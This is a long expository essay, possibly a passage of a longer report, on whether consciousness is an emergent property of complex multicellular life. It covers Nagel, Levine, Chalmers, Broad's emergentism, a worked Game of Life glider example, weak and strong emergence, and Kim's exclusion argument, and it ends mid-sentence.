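# Consciousness as an emergent property of complex multicellular life

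## What the claim says and what is needed to judge it

Consciousness here means having experiences, such as feeling pain, seeing a colour or smelling smoke. Many biologists and philosophers believe that nothing had experiences until sufficiently complex living things evolved, and that experience arises from the way their parts are organised. They call it an emergent property, meaning a property of a whole that depends on the parts and their organisation but that none of the parts has. Other philosophers argue that experience cannot arise from things that entirely lack it, so it must be a basic feature of the universe, like mass and electric charge.

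The emergence claim is really three claims. Feinberg and Mallatt (2020), in *Phenomenal Consciousness and Emergence*, defend all of them:

1. Consciousness depends on organised living matter. In their formula, life plus certain special features of the nervous system yields consciousness.
2. The parts of that matter lack it. A single neuron has no experience, and neither did the simple brains from which complex ones evolved.
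3. It had a beginning in time, which they place between 560 and 520 million years ago.

The first claim can be read loosely or strictly. On the loose reading, what an animal experiences depends on what goes on in its body and brain, which hardly anyone disputes. Chalmers, a leading critic of physical explanations of experience, writes in *Facing Up to the Problem of Consciousness* (1995) that it is widely agreed that experience arises from a physical basis. Someone who thinks that electrons have a faint experience of their own could also accept the loose reading. The strict reading is that there is no experience anywhere without organised living matter. The third claim then follows, because living matter had a beginning. The second claim follows for atoms and molecules, which are not alive, but not for cells. A cell is itself organised living matter, so anyone defending the second claim needs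 a separate reason to hold that a neuron or a bacterium feels nothing.

Being organised and being alive are also separate requirements. Functionalists, who identify a mental state with the causal role it plays, think very different materials could play the same role. They can accept that experience depends on organisation and still doubt that the organised thing has to be alive.

### Experience, self-awareness and intelligence

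*What Is It Like to Be a Bat?* (Nagel, 1974) gives the usual definition of phenomenal consciousness, that an organism is conscious if and only if "there is something it is like to be that organism". The phrase refers to how things are for the organism itself, not to whether its life resembles ours. Most bats find their way by sonar, and a zoologist can learn how that sonar works without learning how the world seems to the bat. This report also calls phenomenal consciousness "experience" or "sentience".

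Self-awareness requires more than having experiences. Nagel allows that animals without language or thought have experiences, though they have no beliefs about them. An animal can be in pain without noticing that it is the one in pain. Feinberg and Mallatt likewise restrict their theory to "having any experience at all" and set aside reflection, self-consciousness and higher thought. They are therefore trying to date the first feeling of any kind, however dim, which may have come long before any creature could think about its feelings.

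Intelligence is also different from experience. Nagel points out that one could describe a robot that behaved like a person but experienced nothing. He adds that perhaps no such robot could exist, but the concept of experience alone cannot tell us whether it could. Chalmers lists several abilities that people also call "consciousness", including telling stimuli apart, reporting one's own mental states, directing attention and deliberately controlling behaviour. He complains that authors often begin with the mystery of experience and end with a theory of one of these abilities. The same risk exists in the evolutionary literature, because fossils and behaviour are primarily evidence of what an animal could do.

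### The explanatory gap and the hard problem

The best-known argument that experience is harder to explain than digestion compares the statement that heat is the motion of molecules with the statement that pain is the firing of C-fibres (a type of nerve fibre that philosophers use as a stock example). Levine (1983) argues in *Materialism and Qualia* that the first statement leaves nothing about heat unexplained. Before people knew what heat was, they knew it as whatever makes mercury expand and some gases rise, and physics and chemistry show how moving molecules do these things.

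The second statement also explains what pain does. A sharp object pierces the skin and excites nerve endings, these excite the C-fibres, and the firing sets off movements of avoidance. But nothing about C-fibre firing seems to explain why pain feels the way it does, rather than some other way or like nothing at all. This is the explanatory gap. Levine treats it as a gap in what people can understand, and accepts that pain might still be nothing more than C-fibre firing.

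It follows, Levine argues, that even someone who is sure that pain is a physical state does not know how broadly to define that state. An alien might behave exactly as a person in pain does, but have a hydraulic nervous system in which valves open where human fibres fire. Levine cannot see what evidence would decide whether pain is "firing fibres" or "firing fibres or opening valves", and so whether the alien is in pain. This matters a great deal for any theory about animals, because the same question arises in practice for an octopus or a beetle.

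Chalmers generalises the point. He calls explaining the abilities on his list the "easy problems" because each requires only finding a mechanism that performs the ability, even if the search takes a century or two. The "hard problem" is why performing these functions comes with any experience. He thinks this problem would remain even if every function were explained.

Defenders of emergence often reply that life once seemed just as mysterious. Vitalists believed that living things needed a special force, and biochemistry made the force unnecessary. Chalmers thinks the comparison fails. The vitalists doubted that physical mechanisms could reproduce, adapt and so on, and their doubt ended when biologists found mechanisms that did. Nobody has a similar doubt that brains can tell stimuli apart and report on them.

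Feinberg and Mallatt take the other side. They argue that life supplies an individual body, and with it an individual point of view, and that the special features of complex brains supply the rest. They think the increase in complexity is so large that it looks like a difference in kind. They regard the remaining difference, between having an experience and observing it from outside, as harmless. Having an individual body helps explain why a pain belongs to one animal and not another, but not why there is any pain at all. They concede that life fills only part of the gap, since not all living things are conscious. The rest of the explanation depends on the special brain features, and Chalmers would ask his question again about each of them.

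### Physicalism, supervenience and causal closure

Much of the argument about emergence uses three terms from the philosophy of mind.

Physicalism is the view that everything is physical, or at least that the physical facts constitute and determine everything else. Physicalists accept that animals, debts and governments exist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Physicalism* (2001) uses the example of a court of law. No physical object seems to be identical with the court, yet physicalism might still be true, as long as the physical facts settle all the facts about it.

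One set of properties supervenes on another if there can be no difference in the first without a difference in the second. The philosopher David Lewis gave the example of pictures printed in dots. Two such pictures cannot differ in symmetry or clutter unless they differ somewhere in their dots. If physicalism is true, experiences supervene on the physical facts in the same way.

Supervenience is a weaker relation than it looks. Bennett (2025) stresses in *Supervenience* that a supervenience claim states that one thing constrains another without explaining why. Supervenience is also not enough for physicalism, because a dualist, who thinks experiences are distinct from anything physical, could still hold that they necessarily accompany certain physical states.

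Much also depends on the meaning of "can". Physicalists mean that no possible world could be physically identical to ours but differ in its experiences. Chalmers holds only that additional laws of nature make experience depend on physical processes, and that physics alone would be compatible with there being no experience. Both sides expect the same brain state to accompany the same experience in every experiment, so a perfect record of such correlations would not show which side is right.

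Papineau (2005), in *Causal Closure of the Physical Domain*, defines the causal closure of physics as the claim that any physical effect with a sufficient immediate cause has a sufficient immediate physical cause. When someone raises an arm, for example, activity in the motor cortex causes electrochemical activity in the nerves, which makes the muscle fibres contract. The causes can be traced further back in the same way without leaving physics. Other subjects, such as biology and psychology, are not closed in this way, since a meteorite helped to kill the dinosaurs and a drawing pin on a chair can cause pain.

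The qualification "if it has a sufficient immediate cause at all" allows for quantum mechanics, in which some events are random and physical causes fix only their probabilities. *Causal Closure Principles and Emergentism* compares several versions of the principle, which differ over whether physical causes must be sufficient for an effect or need only fix its probability, so it helps to know which version an argument uses.

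Closure is an empirical claim. The best evidence for it comes from physiology and molecular biology, where more than a century of work on cells and brains has found no sign of special vital or mental forces. Papineau gives this evidence more weight than the conservation of energy, which does not establish closure because Newtonian physics allowed such forces as long as they conserved energy. The biological evidence is strong, but it covers only the systems that biologists have examined. Closure also does not by itself show that everything is physical, because it leaves open that there are non-physical things with no physical effects.

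### Four families of answer

With these terms in hand, the main positions are easy to state.

- **Weak emergence:** the facts about the parts, their relations and the ordinary laws of physics fix the facts about experience completely, as they do for a hurricane.
- **Strong emergence:** experience appears only in certain complex systems, and nobody could deduce it even in principle from the facts about their parts, so that nature must contain further basic laws or powers.
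- **Consciousness as fundamental:** experience is among the basic features of the world and did not have to arise from anything else; in the version known as panpsychism, the basic constituents of matter already have it.
- **Nothing further to explain:** once science has explained what brains do, no separate problem of experience remains.

The last family of views contains two different opinions. Some people in it deny that there is any experience beyond the capacity to discriminate and report. But Papineau (2011) thinks that experiences are real and are material states, and that the impression of a gap comes only from a persistent intuition that dualism is true.

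"Fundamental" is also ambiguous. Chalmers proposes to treat experience as fundamental, alongside mass and charge, and to look for basic laws that connect it with physical processes. In this sense, "fundamental" means that nothing simpler explains experience. Experience could be fundamental in this way without being everywhere, since the laws might apply only to systems with a certain organisation. The view would then be hard to distinguish from strong emergence. Levine noticed that people accept the strength of gravity as a brute fact, but that mentality occurs only in highly organised systems, which seems a strange place to find one. Even so, according to Closer to Truth's *Levine's Explanatory Gap*, his later work has moved towards strong emergence.

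Experiments have not yet narrowed down the competing theories of consciousness. *Consciousness science* (Cleeremans, Mudrik and Seth, 2025) cites a review that counted more than 200 approaches to explaining consciousness, and a survey that found only 7% of experiments on such theories tested more than one at a time.

### A dated history of life

The third part of the emergence claim needs a calendar. Feinberg and Mallatt use the following dates.

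| Event | Approximate date |
|---|---|
| First cells | at least 3.7 billion years ago |
| Eukaryotic cells (larger cells with internal compartments, such as those of animals and plants) | 1.5 billion years ago |
| First animals | 700 to 600 million years ago |
| First nervous systems | 580 million years ago |
| Cambrian explosion, the rapid appearance of most major animal groups | 540 to 500 million years ago |

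Other researchers would change several of these dates. Many of the disagreements involve molecular clocks, which use genetic differences between lineages to estimate when they separated and are calibrated with fossils. Westall (2025) reports in *What the earliest evidence for life tells us about the early evolution* that these clocks put the last common ancestor of all present life between 4.33 and 4.09 billion years ago, well before any undisputed fossil. For the last common ancestor of eukaryotes, *A diverse Palaeoproterozoic microbial ecosystem implies early eukaryogenesis* lists estimates from 2.39 to 0.95 billion years ago.

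The age of animals is in dispute too. *Ediacaran origin and Ediacaran-Cambrian diversification of Metazoa* dates the common ancestor of living animals to between 613 and 593 million years ago, while some early studies gave more than 900 million. *Re-evaluating molecular clock maximum age calibrations revives pre-Ediacaran divergence estimates for animals* argues for an older origin. The oldest unambiguous animal fossils date from about 574 million years ago, but traces of fatty molecules in rock suggest that animals existed at least 75 million years earlier. Molecular clock estimates require a date at which animals did not yet exist, which is hard to establish from the rock record.

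If the simplest cell has some experience, then experience is at least 3.7 billion years old, but if experience requires a nervous system, it is closer to 580 million years old. The choice of threshold therefore moves the beginning of consciousness by more than three billion years, far more than any of these disputes among palaeontologists does.

### Complex, multicellular and neural

The popular form of the claim is that consciousness emerged with "complex multicellular life", but complexity, many cells and nerves did not arrive together. Feinberg and Mallatt give examples that have some of these features without the others. A weather system is complex but not alive. A bacterium has more intricate chemistry than any known non-living system, but it is a single cell. The first animals probably resembled sponges, with many cells and no nerves. Land plants are complex and multicellular, but their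 rigid cell walls prevent branching like that of neurons. Roundworms do have neurons and a simple brain, but Feinberg and Mallatt still class them as unconscious. They also class the cerebellum as unconscious. This complex region of the human brain smooths and coordinates movement without any experience of its own, perhaps because its parts communicate too little with one another.

If Feinberg and Mallatt are right about these cases, the three conditions are not enough for consciousness even together, since the cerebellum meets all of them. Their reasoning about whether any of the conditions is necessary is less secure. They assume that an animal has conscious images if its brain brings together detailed maps from several senses, and that it has feelings if it can learn in complex ways from good and bad results. Both assumptions treat a feature as sufficient for experience, so they give a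 reason to credit a crab with consciousness but no reason to deny it to a roundworm or an oak. They add that the roundworm only reacts, because when it loses a scent trail it searches without a target, as if it had no inner map. That is good evidence about how the worm navigates, but it counts against experience only if feeling requires a map, and a creature might conceivably feel hunger without knowing where it was.

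## Weak and strong emergence

Calling consciousness an emergent property tells us little by itself. Decks of cards and filing cabinets also have properties that their parts lack, as Chalmers (2002) points out in *Varieties of Emergence*. The claim's significance depends on whether the property of the whole follows from the facts about the parts. Someone who knew everything about the cards and their order could work out everything about the deck. The emergentists of the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries thought that chemistry, life and mind could not be worked out from their parts in this way, and the modern distinction between weak and strong emergence grew out of the debate over whether they were right.

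### From Mill to Broad

John Stuart Mill's chapter *Of the Composition of Causes*, first published in 1843, distinguishes two ways in which causes combine. In the first, their joint effect is the sum of their separate effects. For example, a body pushed north by one force and east by another ends up exactly where it would have been if the forces had acted one after the other. Mill called the laws of such cases homopathic. He called laws that are not additive heteropathic, as in chemical combination, where two substances produce a third with quite different properties. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergent Properties*, he thought that heteropathic laws add to the basic laws of physics without replacing them.

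In 1875, the philosopher George Henry Lewes introduced the word "emergent" for Mill's heteropathic effects. He argued that nobody could have discerned nitric acid in nitrogen and oxygen before the experiment, as Hilbert and Sartenaer recount in *The Rise and Fall of a Myth about British Emergentism*. Lloyd Morgan's *Emergence* (1921) gives life, mind and reflective thought as the most striking cases. Samuel Alexander wrote in 1920 that investigators must accept emergent qualities with "natural piety", since their existence "admits no explanation". But he also called his view a species of identity theory, so he may have been closer to weak emergence than this remark suggests.

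In *Mechanism and Its Alternatives*, Broad (1925) gave the definition of emergence that philosophers still quote. He wanted a position between two theories of life. Mechanists thought that one could in theory deduce everything a living body does from the chemistry of its components. Some vitalists thought that living things also contain a special ingredient, an "entelechy", found in nothing else. Broad complained that nobody had ever isolated an entelechy, or moved one from a living man into a corpse to see whether the corpse revived. He proposed instead that living things contain no special ingredient, but that one still could not deduce everything they do from the chemistry of their components, even in theory.

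Suppose that a whole consists of parts A, B and C in a relation R. Broad writes this whole as R(A, B, C). Its characteristic properties are emergent if three things are true:

1. All wholes with parts of the same kinds, in the same kind of relation, have these properties.
2. A, B and C can also occur in wholes where the relation is of a different kind.
3. Nobody could deduce these properties, even in theory, from the most complete knowledge of A, B and C in isolation or in other wholes that lack the form R(A, B, C).

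A mechanist accepts all of this except the claim about deduction.

The words "or in other wholes" matter because Broad admits that nobody can predict what any whole will do from its parts taken singly. Even the rule for adding two forces had to come from experiments in which two forces acted together. But once people know that rule, they can apply it to any arrangement of bodies, so someone who has never seen a clock can predict how one will run from its plan and the general laws of mechanics. As far as Broad knew, no such rule covered silver chloride. A chemist who had studied silver, chlorine and all their other compounds would still have to examine silver chloride itself to learn its properties.

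Critics soon objected that mechanics has no advantage over chemistry, because the laws of motion come from experience too. Broad had already conceded that these laws come from experience. His distinction survives the objection, but it depends on whether chemistry has general rules of composition, and chemists might still discover some.

In this sense of emergence, the whole still depends on its parts. Silver and chlorine combined in the right proportions and arrangement always have the properties of silver chloride. Broad calls a law of this kind "trans-ordinal" because it connects things of one order, such as chemical compounds, with things of the next, such as living bodies. He thought the power of reproduction might depend on such a law, while much about the heartbeat might follow from ordinary physics and chemistry. A trans-ordinal law can suggest experiments and support predictions like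 any other law. It differs only in that nobody can discover it before finding an actual example of the higher-order thing.

### The archangel and the smell of ammonia

Broad separates what is impossible in theory from what is merely too difficult by imagining a mathematical archangel who can do any calculation and easily see the structure of atoms. If mechanists are right about chemistry, the archangel could deduce that nitrogen and hydrogen combine when an electric discharge passes through them, that the compound has three hydrogen atoms to each nitrogen atom, and that it dissolves readily in water. But he could not deduce what ammonia smells like. He could predict changes in the lining of the nose and in the olfactory nerves, but he could not know that any smell would accompany them unless someone told him or he had smelled it for himself.

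Broad concludes that the laws connecting physical events with colours, smells and the like, which he calls "trans-physical", must be emergent however successful chemistry becomes. He argues that we can describe a motion nobody has seen by its direction and speed, but we could not form the concept of sky-blue without having seen it, however much we thought about other colours. So someone who had never seen sky-blue could not work out that a particular vibration goes with it, even if they knew that colours go with vibrations.

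He was more cautious about chemistry and biology. When a law in those sciences seems emergent, it is always possible that people do not know enough about the microscopic structure or that their mathematics is too weak.

### Why consciousness remained

This caution was justified. In 1927 Heitler and London used quantum mechanics to calculate how two hydrogen atoms form a molecule, and chemists went on to explain many properties that Broad had thought they could discover only by observation. The philosopher Jaegwon Kim called this kind of explanation functional reduction. It defines a property by what it does, then identifies something physical that does it.

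*Emergence* (2013), in the Sage Encyclopaedia of the Mind, applies this to the cohesion of water. A substance is cohesive if its parts attract one another. Because of their shape, water molecules have a positive and a negative end, and opposite charges attract, so the molecules form "hydrogen bonds" with each other. These charges and the laws governing them are enough to make water cohesive. Hydrogen sulphide molecules are chemically similar but do not form hydrogen bonds, which is why hydrogen sulphide boils at about −60 °C and water at 100 °C.

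Molecular biologists explained reproduction in much the same way. Cells copy their DNA by using each of its two strands as a template for a new one, and ordinary chemistry explains why the right pieces attach.

The first step is already a problem for experience, because defining pain by what it does leaves unexplained why it feels the way it does, which is Levine's explanatory gap. Consciousness therefore remained a candidate for emergence in Broad's sense after the other examples had been ruled out.

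Historians disagree about whether quantum mechanics ended British emergentism. The philosopher Brian McLaughlin argued in 1992 that it did. Hilbert and Sartenaer searched the literature of the period and found nobody who treated quantum mechanics as a serious threat to the movement. Several scientists thought the new physics supported emergence, and Niels Bohr held that biology must take the existence of life as an elementary fact. Hilbert and Sartenaer attribute the decline to philosophical criticism. Critics thought it incoherent for something to depend on its parts and yet be independent of them, and the logical empiricists, who hoped to unify the sciences, disliked being told to accept things without explanation. This is good evidence about why people lost interest in emergence, but the emergentists' chemical examples still fail for scientific reasons, regardless of when people noticed.

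Even so, the reduction of chemistry is not quite complete. Broad mentions acetone and propionaldehyde, which contain the same atoms in the same proportions but arranged differently. Calculations in quantum mechanics start from the Hamiltonian, an expression for a system's energy. Scerri (2024) notes in *A Commentary on Robin Hendry's Views on Molecular Structure* that two such compounds have identical Hamiltonians. One cannot strictly derive their different structures from the theory, and philosophers of chemistry still argue about what this implies. But this would not be a problem for the archangel, who can see how the atoms are arranged.

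### Weak emergence, with a worked example

The standard illustration of weak emergence is the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway invented. It takes place on a grid of square cells, each of them live or dead, and each with eight neighbours. At every step all the cells change together according to two rules:

- A live cell stays alive if two or three of its neighbours are live, and otherwise dies.
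- A dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its neighbours are live, and otherwise stays dead.

The pattern called a glider starts with five live cells on an otherwise empty grid. Here are its first four steps, with a hash for each live cell.

```
start      step 1     step 2     step 3     step 4
. # . .    . . . .    . . . .    . . . .    . . . .
. . # .    # . # .    . . # .    . # . .    . . # .
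# # # .    . # # .    # . # .    . . # #    . . . #
. . . .    . # . .    . # # .    . # # .    . # # #
```

The table gives the calculation, identifying each cell by its row number (from the top) and then its column number (from the left). The number after the colon is how many live neighbours the cell has.

| Step | Live cells that die | Live cells that survive | Dead cells that come alive |
|---|---|---|---|
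| 1 | (1,2): 1; (3,1): 1 | (2,3): 3; (3,2): 3; (3,3): 2 | (2,1): 3; (4,2): 3 |
| 2 | (2,1): 1; (3,2): 4 | (2,3): 2; (3,3): 3; (4,2): 2 | (3,1): 3; (4,3): 3 |
| 3 | (2,3): 1; (3,1): 1 | (3,3): 3; (4,2): 3; (4,3): 2 | (2,2): 3; (3,4): 3 |
| 4 | (2,2): 1; (3,3): 4 | (3,4): 2; (4,2): 2; (4,3): 3 | (2,3): 3; (4,4): 3 |

In Conway's Game of Life, a glider returns to its original shape after four steps, one row lower and one column further right. The same rules then apply to the same shape, so on an otherwise empty grid the glider travels diagonally for ever. The cells stay in place and only switch on and off, and the rules do not mention movement. The glider's movement still follows from the rules and the starting position, without any extra law. Chalmers gives gliders as a clear case of weak rather than strong emergence.

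For weak emergence, some philosophers require more than that the lower-level facts fix the higher-level ones. On Mark Bedau's account, as summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a feature is weakly emergent only if one can derive it from earlier facts about the parts, but there is no shorter way to do so than following the parts step by step. A single glider does not meet this condition once someone has noticed its four-step cycle, because they can then predict without a simulation that after 4*n* steps it will be *n* rows lower and *n* columns further right. Larger patterns, in which gliders collide and leave debris, are better examples. Chalmers uses "weak" for whatever is unexpected given the low-level rules, so weak emergence in his sense depends partly on the observer. For consciousness, the important question is whether the physical facts fix it, not how hard or surprising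 the derivation is.

Physicalists have several accounts of how a mental state could be real without being anything beyond the physical. The most common combines functionalism, which defines mental states by their causal roles, with the claim that a state of the nervous system plays the causal role of pain in humans. On another account, each individual pain is a physical event, but pain in general is not identical to any one physical kind, just as every red thing is a particular shade of red but redness is not any one shade.

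A critic may ask why pains should count as real if the physical facts already settle everything. Words like "cell" and "cat" may be only convenient labels for arrangements of particles, but this is hard to believe about "pain", because pain hurts whether or not anyone classifies it.

If consciousness is weakly emergent, experience should either be derivable from neurons and their interactions, as the glider is from cells in the calculation above, or be identical with some physical or functional state. Feinberg and Mallatt, who regard consciousness as weakly emergent, need such a derivation or identity. A list of the brain features that accompany experience would not be enough, because a strong emergentist could accept the same list.

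### Strong emergence

Chalmers calls a higher-level phenomenon strongly emergent if truths about it cannot be deduced, even in principle, from truths about the lower level. He thinks consciousness is the one clear case and cites two well-known reasons. A colour-blind scientist who knew every physical fact about brains still could not deduce what it is like to see red. It also seems coherent to suppose a world physically identical to this one in which nobody is conscious.

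Chalmers calls the additional laws that tie experience to the brain "psychophysical laws", and sees them as similar to Broad's trans-ordinal laws.

His disagreement with physicalists is about the kind of necessity involved. Some things are metaphysically necessary, meaning they could not have been otherwise under any laws, just as a triangle could not have had four sides. Other things are necessary only given the laws of nature. Masses attract each other, for example, but under different laws they might not have. Weak emergentists usually hold that the physical facts make experience metaphysically necessary, and strong emergentists that they make it necessary only given the laws of nature.

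The Sage Encyclopaedia of the Mind explains the difference by supposing that God has created all the basic physical things and established the laws of physics. A physicalist would say that God has nothing left to do, while a strong emergentist would say that God must still make the laws linking the physical to the mental.

Some physicists believe that strong emergence occurs outside the mind, though McKenzie's impression in *Emergence* (2025) is that most accept only weak emergence. Ellis and Drossel argue that microscopic explanations of solids and liquids often rely on macroscopic concepts that are foreign to the microscopic theory. Chalmers's treatment of chemistry suggests the reply that even if the laws of chemistry do not follow from the laws of physics, anyone who knew where every atom was at every moment could work out where all the molecules were. The complete physical facts include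 much more than the laws, but Chalmers thinks that experience does not follow even from them.

A strong emergentist needs a law of the form "whenever a system has organisation O, it has experience E", and the law must specify O. Someone who thinks that only living things can be conscious would have to include being alive in O, while a functionalist would leave it out. The strong emergentist may also need a great many of these laws. Broad thought that each irreducible kind of sensory quality, such as colour, smell or temperature, would need at least one.

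Levine's doubt about brute facts that hold only in highly organised systems applies to all such laws. Another difficulty is that it is often vague which particles belong to an animal, and some philosophers doubt that a basic law could refer to anything vague. Strong emergentists reply that physicists have added basic laws before, for electromagnetism and the weak nuclear force, when the known laws could not explain the evidence.

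O'Connor and Wong, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, propose that matter may always have had a disposition to produce experience, which takes effect only when its parts have the right structure. An observer before any brain existed would have seen no sign of this disposition. The proposal makes the arrival of experience seem less arbitrary by giving it a source in ordinary matter, but it leaves open which structure triggers the disposition.

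### Does the failure to deduce experience show that it is something new?

Chalmers argues that experience is something over and above the physical because nobody could deduce the facts about experience from the physical facts. Many physicalists, whom Chalmers calls type-B physicalists, accept this premise but reject the conclusion. They reply that experience is identical to something physical, and that people discover such identities rather than deduce them.

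Lois Lane may know that Clark Kent is in the newspaper office and be unable to deduce that Superman is there, because she does not realise that she has two ways of thinking about one man. Similarly, people knew water for thousands of years before chemists discovered that it is H2O. Nobody could have deduced this from the meaning of the word "water", yet water is just H2O. Pain might be a state of the brain in the same way. People can think of that state in scientific terms or through a concept they have from feeling pain, but they cannot get from one way of thinking to the other by reasoning alone.

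If experience is identical to a physical process, no law is needed to link the two, just as no law is needed to make Superman appear wherever Clark Kent does. Nobody could deduce experience from physics, but the physical facts would still determine it completely, so it would be weakly emergent.

The strong emergentist can answer that the identity of water with H2O is a poor precedent. Before chemistry, people identified water as the clear liquid that falls as rain and fills the lakes. The archangel could see that H2O fits this description and deduce that it is water. Chemists needed experiments only because they did not know all the facts. Lois Lane could likewise deduce that Clark Kent is Superman from a full record of where one man went and when he changed his clothes. Chalmers argues that a being who knew all the physical facts and all the facts about consciousness could deduce the facts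 of chemistry, biology and economics in the same way. But people identify pain by how it feels and not by what it does, so even the archangel could not deduce an identity between pain and a brain state. That makes such an identity look rather like a basic law.

This answer shows that experience is an exception but doesn't explain why. If people get their concept of pain from having pains, then no physical description will supply that concept, whether or not pain is physical. The archangel should therefore fail either way, and his failure doesn't favor either view. This reply is especially strong against Broad, because his argument about sky-blue was explicitly about how people acquire the concept.

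Strong emergentists argue that pain is something new because nobody could deduce it from the physical facts. They must also assume that a perfect reasoner who knew all the physical facts could deduce every true identity between something physical and something else. This assumption holds for water, heat and Superman, but these cases are weak support for applying it to pain, because people think of pain through a concept they can get only by being in pain, and they think of none of the other three in this way. Physicalists, however, have shown only that pain could be a brain state, not that it is one.

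### The objection from scientific method

The complexity researcher Rizi (2025) makes a different objection in *What is emergence, after all?* Rizi treats emergence as a kind of compression, in which a macroscopic description is emergent if it leaves out most of the microscopic detail and still predicts well. The temperature of a gas, for example, depends only on the mass of the particles and the average of their squared speeds. Its relative fluctuations shrink as 1/√*N*, where *N* is the number of particles, so temperature is sharply defined for a roomful of air but means little for a handful of molecules. This is weak emergence, whereas Rizi argues that claiming strong emergence for consciousness brings in causal principles with no basis in how the components behave, which "steps outside the scope of scientific method".

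Rizi is right that some ambitious claims about emergence have produced nothing testable. But a basic law is not unscientific merely because it applies only to complex systems, and Broad had already pointed out that one could use such a law to make predictions. Psychophysical laws also need not introduce new causes into the brain, though if they don't, it is unclear whether experience has any effects. Rizi's claim that any measurable property is physical does not settle the question, because researchers measure brain activity, behaviour and reports, and the strong emergentist denies that experience is any of these.

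The objection has more force against strong emergence as its defenders usually present it. Chalmers argues that there are psychophysical laws but does not state one in *Varieties of Emergence*. Researchers cannot test the bare claim that such a law exists, though they could test a law that specified the required organisation exactly, at least against what people report.

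## Whether emergent consciousness could cause anything

Natural selection can favour a trait only if the trait affects how well its bearers survive or reproduce. Biologists who say that consciousness evolved because it was useful therefore assume that experiences have effects. Psychophysical laws alone do not guarantee this, because they might only link experiences to certain brain states, while the brain states cause all the behaviour. In that case, selection would have shaped brains, and experience would have been a by-product.

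### Pleasure, pain and natural selection

The psychologist William James, in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), attacked the view that consciousness has no effects, which philosophers now call epiphenomenalism. The biologist Thomas Huxley had compared consciousness in animals to the steam whistle of a locomotive, which accompanies the engine's work without influencing it, and he thought the same was true of people. The philosopher Shadworth Hodgson compared feelings to the colours on a mosaic, whose stones hold each other in place without any help from the colours. Hodgson also concluded that feelings cannot cause each other. On his view, when good news is followed by joy, the event in the nerves that accompanies hearing the news produces the one that accompanies the joy.

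James replied that feelings match the body's needs too well to have no effects. Burns, hunger and suffocation are unpleasant, while eating when hungry and resting when tired are pleasant. If feelings affect behaviour, natural selection explains the match, since an animal that enjoyed suffocating might hold its head under water and die within four or five minutes. But if feelings have no effects, burning could have been delightful and breathing agonising without changing how any animal behaves. James knew of exceptions, such as the pleasure of getting drunk, but thought they involved experiences that were rare or not vital. He quoted the physiologist Fick's remark that if all rivers ran with alcohol, people would have evolved either to hate it or to drink it safely.

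James also noticed that consciousness is most intense when people hesitate, as before a dangerous leap, and fades when they act from habit. This is weaker evidence because the brain presumably works differently in the two cases, so an epiphenomenalist would expect the experience to differ too.

The usual reply to the argument from pleasure and pain is that selection often preserves useless features because they come with useful ones. Haemoglobin makes blood red, but selection favoured haemoglobin because it carries oxygen. Selection might likewise have favoured brains that avoid injury, with pain as a by-product.

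This explains how pain could spread without causing anything, but not why it is unpleasant. Selection would have favored the same brain states if the laws linking them to feelings had attached delight to them instead. The epiphenomenalist has to add that the laws happen to attach unpleasant feelings to the states that make animals avoid things. One general law might do this for all feelings at once, but the match between feelings and behavior would still be a coincidence.

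James's own view has a similar difficulty. If pain is distinct from the behaviour it causes, his view must explain why pain leads animals to avoid its source rather than seek it out. This is least surprising if, as functionalists would say, part of being unpleasant is making an animal want something to stop. James's argument therefore counts against epiphenomenalism but does not especially support strong emergence.

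### Kim's exclusion argument

Suppose that a cook picks up a hot pan, holds on for a moment to save the dinner, and then lets go because it hurts. The delay matters because the fastest withdrawal from heat is a spinal reflex that begins before anyone feels pain. Jaegwon Kim argued that five plausible assumptions about such a case cannot all be true. The table follows the version of his argument in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

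| Assumption | In the cook's case | Who rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| Dependence | The pain requires some underlying brain state, and that brain state guarantees the pain | Dualists who think the mind is a separate substance, and some strong emergentists |
| Reality | The pain exists | Eliminativists, who deny that there are any such states |
| Efficacy | The pain makes the hand withdraw | Epiphenomenalists |
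| Distinctness | The pain is not the same thing as the brain state | Identity theorists |
| Causal closure | The hand's movement has a sufficient physical cause | Most strong emergentists |

Together, closure, efficacy and distinctness imply that the movement of the hand has two causes. The movement is a physical event, so by closure it has a sufficient physical cause, presumably the brain state that underlies the pain, which would have been enough without the pain itself. By efficacy, the pain also causes the movement, and by distinctness, the pain is not the same thing as the brain state.

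Philosophers call this overdetermination. It can happen, as when two members of a firing squad hit the prisoner's heart at the same instant, but it would be very strange if it happened every time anyone acted on a feeling. Kim concluded that one of the assumptions must be false and recommended giving up distinctness.

Kim argued that the pain could not avoid this competition by causing only other mental states, such as a decision to buy oven gloves. The decision depends on a brain state of its own, and once that brain state occurs, the decision does too. So the pain could produce the decision only by producing that brain state, which is a physical effect like the movement of the hand.

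Kistler, in *The Material Mind* (2025), objects to this step. A triangle on paper may have equal sides because someone drew it that way, and also because it has equal angles. These explanations don't compete, because only the first is causal. Similarly, the brain state underlying a decision determines the decision at the same moment rather than causing it, so the pain could still cause the decision. Kistler seems right about this, but his point doesn't help with the case of the hand, where both the pain and the brain state are supposed to be causes.

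### Responses that keep physics complete

If the pain is the brain state, there is only one cause, and selection can favour the pain by favouring the brain state. The same is true if only individual pains, and not pain in general, are identical to physical events. But critics of that more modest view ask whether the event moves the hand because it is painful or because certain neurons are firing. Kim himself doubted that physical science could explain how experiences feel, and in 2005 he expressed sympathy with epiphenomenalism about those qualities.

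The philosopher Jessica Wilson keeps pain distinct from the brain state without adding a second cause. In her view, an emergent property has some, but not all, of the causal powers of the state it depends on. The pain and the brain state share the power to make the hand withdraw, but the brain state also has powers unrelated to pain, such as the power to produce a particular reading on an electrode. When the hand withdraws, only the one shared power is at work, so the case is unlike that of the two bullets. Wilson can accept all five assumptions because she instead rejects the step from two causes to an objectionable kind of overdetermination.

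Her account works well for properties that consist entirely of what they enable a thing to do, but it is less clear that it works for experience. If there is more to a pain than its powers, then showing that the brain state has all of those powers doesn't show that the pain itself is physical, or that the way it feels contributes anything. People who find the explanatory gap persuasive will say that the account leaves out the feeling.

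Stephen Yablo argued in 1992 that a good cause includes what made the difference and leaves out irrelevant detail. In his example, a pigeon that has learned to peck at red things pecks at a scarlet one. Its being red explains the pecking better than its being scarlet, because the pigeon would have pecked at crimson too. Similarly, if a few of the cook's neurons had fired differently but the pain had been the same, the hand would still have moved. By this reasoning, the pain is a better candidate for the cause than the exact brain state. Measures such as "effective information" are attempts to quantify this idea.

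Yablo thinks that pain is related to its underlying brain states as red is to scarlet. Kistler gives two reasons to doubt this:

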